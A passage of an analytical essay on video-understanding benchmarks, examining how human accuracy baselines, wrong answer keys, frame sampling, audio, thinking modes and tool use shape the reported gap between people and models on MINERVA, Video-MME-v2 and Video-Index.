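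- **What happens with the options alone, and in a different order?** Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions with the options in eight different orders. The median spread between its best and worst accuracy on a benchmark was 5 points, and it changed its answer on a median of 37% of the questions. Averaging over several orders removes much of this noise.
- **Does the test claim to measure movement or order?** If so, there should be scores for a single frame and for shuffled frames, with the chance level next to them.
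- **How many of the questions are really different?** In 63 of the 115 benchmarks, at least half of the questions are near-duplicates. By a measure of diversity that counts 200 unrelated questions as 200 and 200 identical ones as 1, a typical sample of 200 is worth 32, so the true margin of error may be much wider than the number of questions suggests. *Video-MME-v2* does better, at 62.
- **How well do people do without the video?** They can spot an odd option too. Volunteers who had only the text of Video-Index scored 17.5%, close to the 18.7% of GPT-6 Astra, so hints in the text are unlikely to explain that model's lead there.

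## How human accuracy is measured

To measure human accuracy, researchers have to decide who answers, how many questions they answer, how long they have, and whether they can replay the video or look things up. Someone who watches a clip once, in a hurry, will get a different score from someone who replays it for half an hour, and a paper could report either score as "human accuracy".

A human accuracy figure can be an average, which shows how well a typical member of some group does, or a ceiling, which shows the best result people can reach, for instance by combining their answers. Suppose three people each answer 92.5% of the questions correctly, make unrelated mistakes and go with the majority. If p is one person's accuracy, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 98.4%. The real figure would be lower because people tend to miss the same hard questions. Still, a model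 that scored 95% could be ahead of the average person and behind a group of three.

### Who answers

MINERVA's human accuracy of 92.5% is an average from raters who had not helped to write the questions. They gave 1,402 right answers and 113 wrong ones. Nagrani and colleagues had a second rater check 10% of the data to measure agreement, but they don't report the result, which would have helped to explain the wrong answers. If two people independently choose the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may well be wrong, but if they choose different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake.

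The 94.9% human score on *Video-MME-v2* comes from the quality-control team, who reviewed the questions and agreed on revisions with the writers before answering the whole set. Their main advantage was probably familiarity with the test, although the Video-MME Team calls them experts. They may have remembered some answers, and they could already have had questions changed when they disagreed with the key. The score is therefore closer to a ceiling on human accuracy than to an average. This probably has only a modest effect on the gap, since even a human score 5 points lower would leave Gemini 3 Pro almost 24 points behind.

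The reviewers also had sound, and there is no human score for the silent videos. The 94.9% score is therefore a fair comparison only for models that received the sound, subtitles or a transcript.

### Time, replays and reference material

MINERVA's raters could take as long as they liked and replay any part of the video, which matters most for counting and small details. One Video-Index question uses a five-minute recording from a camera worn by someone walking through a furniture shop. It asks how many price tags the wearer has touched since closing a nightstand drawer. The answer is four, and none of the models that Song and colleagues discuss for this question got it right. A person who can go back to the drawer and count from there has a good chance, but someone who sees the question only after watching once would have to guess.

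MINERVA's raters could replay videos without limit, but they still scored lower on long videos than on short ones. Their accuracy was 95.8% on videos under five minutes, about 3 points above their overall score. They may have stopped searching the longer videos too early, or the questions about those videos may be harder.

Access to reference material can matter far more. On *MMVU*, a test of specialist knowledge that Zhao, Xie and colleagues published in 2025, experts answered about half of the questions correctly from memory and about 87% when they could look things up. This difference is larger than the gap between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MINERVA.

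The right score depends on the purpose of the comparison. A model without a search engine also works from memory, so using the closed-book score compares both sides under the same conditions. But a hospital that wants to know whether a model can replace a specialist should use the open-book score, because specialists look things up at work.

### How many questions people answer

Human answers are expensive, so many teams collect them for only part of a test. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,600 multiple-choice questions about story-based clips of up to five minutes. Six graduate volunteers answered 161 of the questions and got 125 right, or 77.6% (95% interval: 70.6% to 83.4%).

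The interval isn't symmetrical around 77.6% because it matches Wilson's formula, which works better than the simpler one for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the accuracy, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.7% on the questions for which it gave a usable answer, so the human lead could be anywhere from 3 to 16 points, before allowing for error in the model's score. The 161 questions the volunteers answered may also have been easier or harder than the rest, so the comparison should use the model's score on the same 161.

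The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, not people. Suppose graduate volunteers' abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of six volunteers then has a standard error of 8/√6 = 3.3 points, about the same as the error from having only 161 questions. Together, the two errors widen the margin from 6 points either way to about 9. Adding questions would not remove the error from having only six people.

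The questions may explain why the volunteers scored so much lower than MINERVA's raters. Models drafted the questions, and when a small video model answered one correctly, a stronger model rewrote the wrong options to make them more tempting. Many questions are also about social relationships, story or the way a scene is presented, on which sensible viewers can disagree. Human annotators did, however, check that each question had only one correct option.

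Liu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 to 0.94 between their annotators and reviewers for transcripts, timings, speaker identities and decisions to discard material. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of cases on which two people agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These values are weak evidence of whether two people who watched a clip separately would choose the same answer to a question, because they don't cover answers to questions and the reviewers could see the first annotator's work.

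The volunteers on Video-Index also seem to have answered only a sample of the questions. They scored 56% on perception, 68% on time, 56% on space and physics, and 40% on reasoning and knowledge. All four scores are multiples of 4, which fits a sample of 25 questions per group, or 100 in total. The scores can't come from one answer to each of the 210 questions in a group, because no number of correct answers out of 210 rounds to 56.0%.

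Fifty questions per group, or 200 in total, would also fit the reported scores, including the 17.5% that volunteers scored without the video. That score is impossible with one answer to each of 100 questions. The overall human score of 55.0% has a margin of error of about ±10 points with 100 questions and ±7 with 200. GPT-6 Astra's 24-point lead over humans is well outside both margins. The difference between humans and Claude Opus 5 with fixed input is too small to show which is more accurate.

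### When people disagree with the answer key

MINERVA's raters scored much lower than usual on two genres, with 76.3% on technology and AI videos and 80.5% on how-to videos. These percentages are consistent with missing 9 of 38 questions in the first genre and 16 of 82 in the second. At their overall error rate, the raters would have missed about 3 in the first and 6 in the second, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

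Some questions are hard even for a careful person. One asks for the sum of all the numbers visible on a small connector that an electrician holds up. There are nine numbers, including 0.14 and 0.2, and misreading any of them gives the wrong total.

People may also have answered incorrectly because they lacked knowledge of the subject. The question writers had to know their subject, but the people answering were told only to watch the video and choose an answer.

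The answer key can also be wrong or debatable. For example, one question is how many passes the white team made right before its first goal in an ice hockey game. The question's writer saw two passes and then a shot. In the replay, the puck bounced off another white player's stick on its way into the goal, so the writer counted the shot as a third pass and made 3 the right answer. But 2 is also an option, and someone who considers a deflected shot a shot would choose it and be marked wrong.

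A specialist could quickly find out which explanation fits the 25 misses in these two genres by going to the moments listed in each reasoning trace and deciding whether the answer key is right.

### What wrong keys do to the gap

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, someone who knows every correct answer scores 95%. A model that scores much higher must be reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

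Wrong keys also shrink the measured gap. A wrong key takes credit away from whoever gives the true answer, and as long as people are ahead, they do that more often than the model. Let h and m be the shares of questions that people and the model truly answer correctly, e the share of wrong keys and n the number of options. If everyone who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, then

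measured gap = (h − m) × (1 − e × n/(n − 1))

Suppose people can correctly answer 97% of the questions on a five-option test, a model can answer 70%, and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. People would then score 92.2% and the model 66.9%, so the measured gap would be 25.3 points instead of 27. These scores are close to the actual results on MINERVA. A few dozen wrong keys could therefore account for most of the human errors on MINERVA and still change the gap by less than 2 points, though this example doesn't show that 5% of its keys are wrong.

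The effect is larger if the wrong keys match the mistakes that models make, which can happen when a model wrote or checked the keys. If the model in the same example chooses the answer wrongly marked as correct on 80% of the questions with wrong keys, its score rises to 70.5% and the gap falls to 21.7 points. The measured gap can therefore be several points too small even when only one key in twenty is wrong.

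People's careless mistakes also narrow the measured gap between them and the models, but more replays or a second opinion can correct these mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, even a careful person who answers correctly is marked wrong.

### Why volunteers scored only 55% on Video-Index

To find the hardest questions, Song and colleagues started with 63,630 that had survived their shortcut tests. They scored each question on how close each of five types of attack had come to the right answer. They then ranked the questions by the attack that came closest and kept the 3,000 where that attack was furthest from the right answer.

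Some features that make a question hard for a small model, such as tiny details, long videos and repeated actions to count, also make it hard for people. Selecting the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model's answers match the key on 70% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones. Removing the questions it is marked right on leaves 285 sound questions and 45 with wrong keys, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 14%.

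Song and colleagues noticed the problem and had Claude Opus 5 check the answer keys. Claude received each question with its options, the marked answer and up to 32 frames of the video, and if it couldn't confirm the answer, it tried again with up to 512. It checked 2,935 questions and judged that the video contradicted the marked answer in 614, about one in five. The team dropped those, along with questions that depended on a particular definition and most of the questions about videos under a minute long whose answers Claude couldn't confirm.

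This check probably removed many bad questions, but it could lower the human score relative to the models' scores in two ways:

- Claude may have rejected questions whose keys were right. If it missed a quick event between two frames, for example, the test would lose a question on which people beat models.
- Some wrong keys probably remain. Of the final 840 questions, 219 are about videos of at least a minute in which Claude could neither confirm the marked answer nor rule it out. If one in five of those keys is wrong, that alone takes about 5 points off the highest score a person can reach.

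The selection rule partly addresses the worry about bias because it ignored the accuracy of the reference model, which was also Claude Opus 5. But Claude's verdicts still decided which questions were eligible. On the other hand, confirming an answer is much easier than finding it. Claude judged 533 of the final answers to be supported by the video, yet with fixed input it answered only 477 of the 840 questions correctly.

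The current test also includes 738 questions from an earlier version, which did limit the reference model's accuracy. This would tend to bias the test in the other direction, making it harder for Claude than for people. It is hard to say which effect is larger for Claude, and both should be weaker for models from other companies.

Wrong answer keys alone are unlikely to explain the low human score. If people got 90% of the questions with correct keys right and never matched a wrong key, 39% of the keys would have to be wrong for people to score 55%. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3%. If it also got 90% of the questions with correct keys right, it would have to match more than 60% of the wrong keys. That is implausible for questions from 76 different benchmarks, even if models wrote some of the keys.

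Difficulty and effort must therefore account for much of the 45% that the volunteers missed. Video-Index includes 28 questions from *Video-MME-v2*. These could have come mainly from the 160 or so that the *Video-MME-v2* reviewers missed, but volunteers new to the videos may also have missed questions that the reviewers found easy.

Two further measurements would help separate these causes. Testing people on an unfiltered sample from the same benchmarks would show how much the selection matters. Song and colleagues have such a sample of 834 questions, and Claude Opus 5 scored 66.7% on it, about 10 points above its score on Video-Index. Giving a small group unlimited time on the questions the volunteers missed would show how many of those questions a determined person can answer.

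### The minimum to report

A useful account of a human baseline fits in one paragraph. With invented numbers, it could read as follows:

Thirty adults who had never seen the test each answered 30 questions from a random sample of 300, so three people answered each question. They could hear the audio and could pause and replay the video, but could not search the internet. They took an average of 14 minutes per question. Individual accuracy was 91% (95% interval 88 to 94), and the majority answer was right on 95% of the questions. Two specialists reviewed every question that most people missed and found that the answer key was wrong for six of them. The best model scored 70% on the same 300 questions.

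This lets a reader tell whether the human score is an average or a ceiling, check its margin of error and see how many of people's recorded mistakes came from errors in the answer key. The exercise would take 210 hours of answering time, about 6% of the time people spent building *Video-MME-v2*.

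## How much of the video the model is given

MINERVA's human raters had the complete video, with sound, while the models had a transcript and between 64 and 1,024 still frames. Nagrani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64 frames because of limits on what those companies' services would accept. GPT-4.1 got 256 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 1,024. Part of the gap between people and models may therefore come from information the models didn't receive. Tests that give the same model different inputs indicate roughly how large that part is.

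### What falls between the frames

If a video lasts T seconds and a model gets N evenly spaced frames, the frames are T/N seconds apart. An event that lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment appears in at least one frame with probability dN/T, or with certainty if dN/T is 1 or more.

| Frames | Interval in a 12-minute video | Chance that a one-second event appears | Interval in a 100-minute video |
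|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.3 s | 9% | 94 s |
| 256 | 2.8 s | 36% | 23 s |
| 1,024 | 0.7 s | 100% | 5.9 s |

A frame that captures the event still shows only one instant. A pass may look like a ball in the air between two players, with no sign of who threw it. The model then needs a second frame or has to infer the thrower from who holds the ball later. With 1,024 frames over 12 minutes, a one-second event appears in two frames about 42% of the time and in one frame otherwise.

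MINERVA's reasoning traces refer to four moments on average. If each moment lasted one second, 256 frames spread over 12 minutes would catch any one of them about 36% of the time and all four only 1.6% of the time. A model that needed all four and guessed whenever it missed one would score about 21%. GPT-4.1 scored 54.0% with 256 frames, so most of the evidence must stay visible for longer, show up afterwards (as a basket does on the scoreboard) or be in the transcript.

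The number of frames a model can take in also depends on their resolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses 258 tokens for a frame at medium resolution and 66 at low resolution (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, *Active Video Perception*, 2025), so almost four times as many low-resolution frames fit in the same number of tokens. According to Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, the low setting lets the model take in about six hours of video and lowers its Video-MME score only from 85.2% to 84.7%. This small drop is weak evidence that resolution doesn't matter, because a model can answer more than half of the Video-MME questions without any images.

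Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B either sharper frames or more frames on the benchmarks that had survived their first three levels of attack. Sharper frames helped clearly more on 11 benchmarks, and extra frames helped clearly more on 3. On the rest, the two gains were within 5 points of each other. Sharper frames helped with small details, such as those in slides and medical videos, while extra frames helped with brief events. MINERVA has questions of both kinds, and GPT-4.1 was tested on it with image resolution set to low, so it may have been unable to read some scoreboards and labels.

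### Frames, transcript and instructions on MINERVA

Nagrani and colleagues varied the number of frames and the transcript for three models. The maximum was 250 frames for GPT-4o, 256 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 768 for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Accuracy on MINERVA (%) | 64 frames and transcript | Maximum frames, no transcript | Maximum frames and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.9 | 49.7 | 53.5 |
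| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.0 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gained almost 6 points when given about four times as many frames, while Qwen2.5-VL gained only 2 points from up to twelve times as many. Adding the transcript raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 3.8 points and the other two models' scores by 0.7 each. GPT-4o's small gain is surprising, since the transcript had raised its score by almost 10 points when it had no images. Presumably it could also use the frames to answer most of the questions that the transcript had helped with.

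Some of these differences are too small to mean much. If a change in the input switches the answers to 20% of the 1,515 questions from right to wrong or the reverse, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 1.96 × √(0.2/1,515), or 2.3 points, so a gain of 0.7 points could easily be luck.

The number of frames each model is given can change which one scores higher. In the main results, GPT-4o scored 2 points higher than o1, which scored 43.5%. But o1 had only 64 frames, and when GPT-4o also had 64, it scored 39.7%, almost 4 points below o1.

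Extra frames eventually stop helping. Gemini 2.0 Flash levelled off at about 256 frames and did slightly worse with 2,048. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its thinking mode, gained only 1.5 points, from 64.7% with 256 frames to 66.2% with 1,024. In a 12-minute video, those extra frames raise the chance of capturing a one-second event from about a third to certainty. Either few questions depend on such brief events, or the model makes poor use of the extra frames. In both cases, more frames alone are unlikely to close much of the 26-point gap.

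Changing the instructions helped more than quadrupling the number of frames did. Asking for an explanation and listing the criteria for good reasoning (accurate perception, correct times for each piece of evidence, sound logic and no missing steps) together raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 7 points, from 46.5% to 53.5%. Nagrani and colleagues chose these instructions because they worked best for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MINERVA itself, then used them for the other models, with adjustments where developers recommended them. This could slightly favour the Gemini family, since a GPT or Qwen model might have scored higher with a different wording that nobody looked for.

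### Thinking

Nagrani and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with its thinking mode switched off.

| Frames | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 1.6 |
| 512 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,024 | 63.9 | 66.2 | 2.3 |

They concluded that thinking helps more as the number of frames grows. The gain is smallest with 256 frames, but it doesn't rise steadily, and with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, the three gains may not differ. It is safer to say that thinking adds 2 or 3 points. Even with thinking off, the standard instructions ask for a written explanation, so the gain over a model that doesn't reason at all might be larger.

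Thinking can also lower scores. On *Video-MME-v2*, where many models took the test with and without it, the results vary widely:

| Accuracy with 64 frames (%) | Subtitles, thinking off | Subtitles, thinking on | No subtitles, thinking off | No subtitles, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39.2 | 45.1 | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.7 | 37.2 | 27.9 | 27.0 |
| KimiVL-16B | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 27.3 |

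The Video-MME Team suggests that thinking relies on text. Subtitles give a model words to reason about, and without them a long chain of reasoning may just add errors. Qwen3.5-122B gained more from thinking when it had subtitles, which fits this explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B's small drop without subtitles also fits, but it is within the margin of error. KimiVL-16B lost about 5 points with or without subtitles, which doesn't fit. Its thinking mode may simply not be very good.

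### Sound and subtitles

Sound makes a much bigger difference on *Video-MME-v2* than the transcript does on MINERVA. Gemini 3 Pro answered 66.1% of the questions correctly with sound and 56.8% without. Its group score, which rewards getting all four questions about a video right, fell from 49.4 to 38.2. GPT-5, which was given subtitles instead of sound, answered 55.6% correctly with them and 44.7% without.

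The two tests differ in this way largely because of their questions. MINERVA was designed to put less emphasis on speech, while *Video-MME-v2* includes questions about how sound and pictures fit together, such as whether the tone matches the mood. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most without sound on the first of the test's three levels, which includes these questions along with recognition and counting. Its group score there fell from 64.0 to 43.2, but only from 50.0 to 45.4 on the second level, which covers actions, order and causes.

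A transcript is also a poor substitute for sound when the evidence isn't speech. In one MINERVA question about a wrestling show, the correct answer is that the crowd boos loudly after the announcer says what the winner will get. A person can hear the booing, but automatic speech recognition is designed to write down words, and still frames show at best some unhappy faces. Nagrani and colleagues don't say how many questions depend on sounds other than speech. Testing a model that accepts audio, once with the sound and once with only the transcript, would show how much of the gap between humans and models on MINERVA comes from this difference in input.

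### Longer videos

All the video models that Nagrani and colleagues tested did worse as the videos got longer. A fixed limit on the number of frames would produce this pattern, since 1,024 frames are 0.3 seconds apart in a five-minute video and almost 6 seconds apart in a 100-minute one. But people, who can watch every second, also do best on videos under five minutes (95.8%), so some of the models' decline probably has other causes, such as harder questions.

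Song and colleagues tested the effect of frame count separately by varying it from 32 upwards on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. Accuracy rose by at least 5 points on 18 of them. On 9, it was still rising at 600 frames, the limit of that test. In another test with smaller images, only two benchmarks, TimeScope and LongTimeScope, kept improving between 512 and 1,024 frames.

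The lack of a gain on the other 12 benchmarks is harder to interpret. As Song and colleagues point out, the questions may need only a few frames even though the videos are long, or the model may be unable to handle so many images. Results from *Video-MME-v2* make the second explanation plausible. Its videos average 10.4 minutes, so going from 64 to 512 frames shortens the interval between frames from about 10 seconds to 1.2. Without subtitles and with thinking on, this change raised Qwen3.5-397B's score from 39.3% to 48.8% but lowered Qwen3.5-35B's from 32.6% to 28.5%. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved from 28.9% to 36.8%.

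### Going back to the video

With tool use, a model can spend its frames where they matter. It could handle the basketball question about Pampanga's 52nd point in five steps:

1. **Choose a moment.** The model takes one low-resolution frame every two seconds from the whole video and looks for the point where the scoreboard changes to 52.
2. **Extract frames.** It takes two sharper frames per second from 07:07 to 07:19, which makes 24.
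3. **Zoom.** It cuts out and enlarges the scoreboard or the number on a player's shirt.
4. **Resample.** If the ball is with one player in one frame and with another in the next, it takes more frames from those few seconds.
5. **Answer.** It counts the passes and chooses an option, or returns to the first step if something is missing.

For a 12-minute video, the first step would use 360 frames at 66 tokens each and the second would use 24 frames at 258 tokens each, for a total of about 30,000 tokens. Sending 1,024 medium-resolution frames instead would use about 264,000 tokens, and only 17 of those frames would show the play.

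Wang and colleagues built a system called AVP that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro in three roles. A planner chooses what to look for, which part of the video to inspect, and at what frame rate and resolution. An observer inspects that part and records what it finds, with timestamps. A reflector then rates from 0 to 1 how well the notes support an answer. If the rating is 0.7 or higher, the system answers. Otherwise, the planner tries again with a note about what is missing, up to a limit of three rounds.

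In one example, the question is where a monument first appears in a particular clip. In the first round, the system sampled the whole video at one frame every two seconds and narrowed the search to the ten seconds after 1:00, but the frames lacked detail. In the second round, it took two sharper frames per second from those ten seconds. The observer found the monument as a small cone on a hill in the upper left, and the reflector accepted the answer.

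On MINERVA, AVP scored 65.6%, compared with 61.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone under the same limits. Most of the improvement came with the first plan, as AVP scored 63.9% after a single round. On LVBench, where videos average more than an hour, the gain was 7.4 points. The larger gain is consistent with tools helping most where evenly spaced frames are far apart, but the two tests also have different questions.

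AVP's main weakness is its first sweep of the video. In a question about three-point shots, it sampled the whole video at one frame every two seconds and missed a shot at 00:20. Because the notes were consistent, the reflector did not catch the error, and the system confidently gave the wrong count. Wang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers on LVBench and attributed 76% to the observer, 16% to the reflector and 8% to the planner. Upgrading the observer from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro also helped more than upgrading the other two roles. For this system, at least, recognizing what was in the frames was a bigger problem than deciding where to look.

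### Larger gains in 2026

Tools helped more on Video-Index, where they raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 by 19.8 points on matched questions, according to Song and colleagues. The overall scores, 56.8% with fixed input and 70.6% with tools, differ by only 13.8 points, and the team doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possible reason is that the 70.6% counts failed runs as wrong answers. If the matched comparison leaves those runs out and the fixed-input score stays about the same, roughly 8% of the runs with tools must have failed. Until the discrepancy is explained, 14 to 20 points is a reasonable range for the gain.

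Choosing the right moments does not explain all of the difference between fixed input and tools. With fixed input, the model got one frame per second, up to 512 frames, and the shorter side of each image was 224 pixels. With tools, it worked from videos stored at two frames per second, could enlarge details and ran at its maximum effort setting. On a typical question with tools, it ran 12 commands, looked at 13 images and took almost three and a half minutes.

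In one question, a video runs backwards, from a butterfly beside its chrysalis to the chrysalis alone, and the model must identify the transformation. With fixed input, Claude Opus 5 chose the usual order, in which an insect becomes a butterfly. With tools, it correctly chose the reverse. The change is easy to follow from a few frames in order, so the tools probably helped here by making the model check the usual order against the video.

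Producing more images doesn't guarantee a better answer. GPT-6 Astra typically produced 8 images per question and took about a minute, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced 79 and took more than three minutes, but GPT-6 Astra scored almost 8 points higher. Each model was also less accurate on the questions for which it produced the most images, though this may just be because models search longest on hard questions.

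Tools also haven't solved the problem of long videos. Accuracy fell from 88.7% on videos under 30 seconds to 67.1% on videos over ten minutes for GPT-6 Astra, from 84.4% to 50.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 86.2% to 46.6% for Claude Opus 5. The setup may partly explain this, because the stored copies had at most 1,024 frames, enough for only eight and a half minutes at two frames per second. An hour-long video had one frame every 3.5 seconds, and searching could not recover what happened in between.

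In September 2026, Google launched its agentic mode, which also lets the model choose between frames, sound and transcript. In *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (2026), Doshi and Lučić of Google DeepMind report up to 88% fewer tokens, up to 66% lower cost and up to 7% better accuracy than with fixed input. These figures don't all come from the same test, as PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) points out. On the long-video test with the 88% saving, the main benefit was a much lower cost, because tokens per question fell from 397,600 to 47,700 while accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 88.5%.

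### One model with two scores

Wang and colleagues measured 61.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools, 4.4 points below the 66.2% in the original MINERVA results. Using the same human score of 92.5%, the gap is 30.7 points in their results and 26.3 in the original.

Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro no transcript and capped its input at 128,000 tokens, or about 496 frames at medium resolution. They also used the June 2025 version of the model, which came after the original test. The smaller number of frames probably mattered little, because the model scored 66.0% with 512 frames in the original test. The missing transcript is a more likely cause of the difference in scores, since having one raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 3.8 points. This is a guess, because neither team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without a transcript. The new version or different instructions may also have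 contributed.

AVP's 65.6% is best compared with the 61.8% baseline, which used the same model with the same limits on its input. The gain is 3.8 points. Comparing AVP with the original 66.2% would wrongly suggest that tools are useless or slightly harmful. Even the 61.8% baseline isn't exact, because the observer alone scored 60.8% in a separate test of AVP's parts, which would make the gain 4.8 points.

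A later system shows the same difficulty. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combined a coordinating model with more than 60 tools for tasks such as reading text, transcribing speech and recognizing faces. With Claude Opus 4.6 as coordinator, the system scored 65.7% on MINERVA. With GLM-5.2, which can't process images and relies entirely on what the tools report, it scored 65.4%. As coordinator, Claude used about 37,000 tokens per question and GLM-5.2 about 34,000, compared with about 262,000 for 1,024 frames.

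These scores look almost identical to AVP's, but this system could use speech and AVP could not. Yang and colleagues also chose which tools to build by analysing MINERVA's reasoning traces. They took only a general list of abilities from the traces, not answers, but the tools may still suit MINERVA better than they suit other tests. They also used the public release of the test, which has 1,357 questions instead of 1,515. If a model scores 20 points lower on the 158 missing questions than on the others, leaving them out raises its score by about 2 points. The human score of 92.5% is for the full set, so the gap between it and 65.7% is not measured on the same questions.

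## The overall gap and how it has moved since 2025

In 2025, people outscored every model on MINERVA by at least 26 points. The four models that cover most of the range did as follows:

| | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Share of the human margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5 | – | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2 | 26.3 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 47% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 35.2 | 57.3 | 21% |
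| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.1 | 57.4 | 21% |

The share of the human margin shows how far a model has come from random guessing towards the human score:

share = (model accuracy − chance) / (human accuracy − chance)

After subtracting the 20% expected from random guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is (66.2 − 20) / (92.5 − 20), or about 64%, of the human score. This correction matters most for weak models. Qwen2.5-VL's 35.1% is more than a third of the uncorrected human score, but random guessing alone would score 20%. The correction also allows a rough comparison between tests with different numbers of options.

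The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26.3 percentage points below people, who answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Nagrani and colleagues write that the model is "almost 30%" behind, which is right only as a relative figure, since 26.3 is 28% of 92.5. The model got 33.8% of the questions wrong and people got 7.5% wrong, so the model made about four and a half times as many errors.

The other six models scored between 31.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 57.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Nagrani and colleagues concluded that open models were catching up with proprietary ones because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVideo2.5 both beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That comparison is weak, since Claude received only 64 frames. The best open model, VideoLLaMA3, scored 35.9%, and the gap between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro was larger than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and people.

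### Gemini 3 Pro on Video-MME-v2

A year later, the gap looked much the same on a different test. On *Video-MME-v2*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 66.1% of the questions correctly and people answered 94.9%, a gap of 28.8 points. Random guessing would score 12.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's margin above that level was 65% of the human margin, almost the same share as Gemini 2.5 Pro's on MINERVA.

The questions are different, and the annotators revised some of them because they were too easy for Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't follow that models had stood still.

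On the test's group score, Gemini 3 Pro gets 49.4 and people get 90.7, which widens the gap to 41.3 points. The scoring rule depends on the kind of group.

In a consistency group, where four questions test one ability, the score is (N/4)², with N as the number of right answers:

| Right answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 0 | 6.25 | 25 | 56.25 | 100 |

In a coherence group, the questions follow a chain of reasoning, and only the correct answers before the first mistake count. The *Video-MME-v2* website describes this cut-off as an addition to the squared rule, so the score is presumably (L/4)², where L is the number of answers that count.

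A model that gets the first, second and fourth questions right and the third wrong scores 56.25% if the questions form a consistency group and 25% if they form a coherence group. If it gets only the first question wrong, it scores zero on a coherence group.

### Does the lower group score show inconsistency?

The Video-MME Team argues that the drop from 66.1 to 49.4 means even the best models often fail to answer related questions correctly together. But squaring lowers every score between 0 and 100%, so some of the drop would happen whatever the pattern of mistakes.

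To see how much, suppose a model gets each question right with probability p, and its success on one question has no bearing on the others. The number of right answers in a group then has mean 4p and variance 4p(1 − p), and the expected score under the squared rule is

p² + p(1 − p)/4

With p = 0.661, this is 0.437 + 0.056 = 0.493. A model that is right 66.1% of the time, independently on each question, would score about 49.3. Gemini 3 Pro got almost exactly that, so the lower number alone doesn't prove that the model is inconsistent.

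The overall group score mixes two rules, so a fairer check uses only the consistency groups:

| | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Score on consistency groups | Score expected from independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.1 | 44.9 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 38.9 | 20.9 | 21.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

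The formula's predictions are close throughout, and it predicts the human score as well as it predicts the models' scores. This evidence is inexact because the Video-MME Team doesn't report accuracy separately for the consistency groups. People lose less under the squared rule because they make fewer mistakes, and there is no sign that their mistakes follow a different pattern from the models'.

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 50.8 rules out the possibility that it has fully mastered about two-thirds of the abilities and lacks the rest. If it had, it would get all four questions right in some groups and none in the others, and it would score 66.1. The lowest score it could get with the same accuracy is about 45, by answering two or three questions correctly in every group. Its actual score is near the bottom of this range, so a right answer to one question about a video is a poor predictor of whether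 the model will get the next one right.

The team also divides the group score by the accuracy to measure robustness. This ratio is about 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. If answers were independent, the ratio under the squared rule would be 0.25 + 0.75p, where p is the accuracy, which gives 75% and 43%. The ratio therefore adds very little information beyond the accuracy itself.

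Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.0 on coherence groups, whereas it would score about 30 if it were right 66.1% of the time at every step, independently. The questions get harder, which makes early mistakes less common and explains part of the difference. But even if accuracy fell from 80% on the first question to 54% on the last, independent answers would give only about 34. Unless the model is much more accurate on these groups than on the test as a whole, its right answers tend to fall in the same groups, as they should if it is following the chain of reasoning.

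The 28.8-point gap is the better measure for comparing models with people, because the 41.3-point gap is mostly the same difference on a scale that makes it look larger.

### Video-Index and the models that lead people

By October 2026, three models with tools scored higher than people on Video-Index. Song and colleagues report these results:

| | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3 | −24.3 |
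| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5 | −16.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6 | −15.6 |
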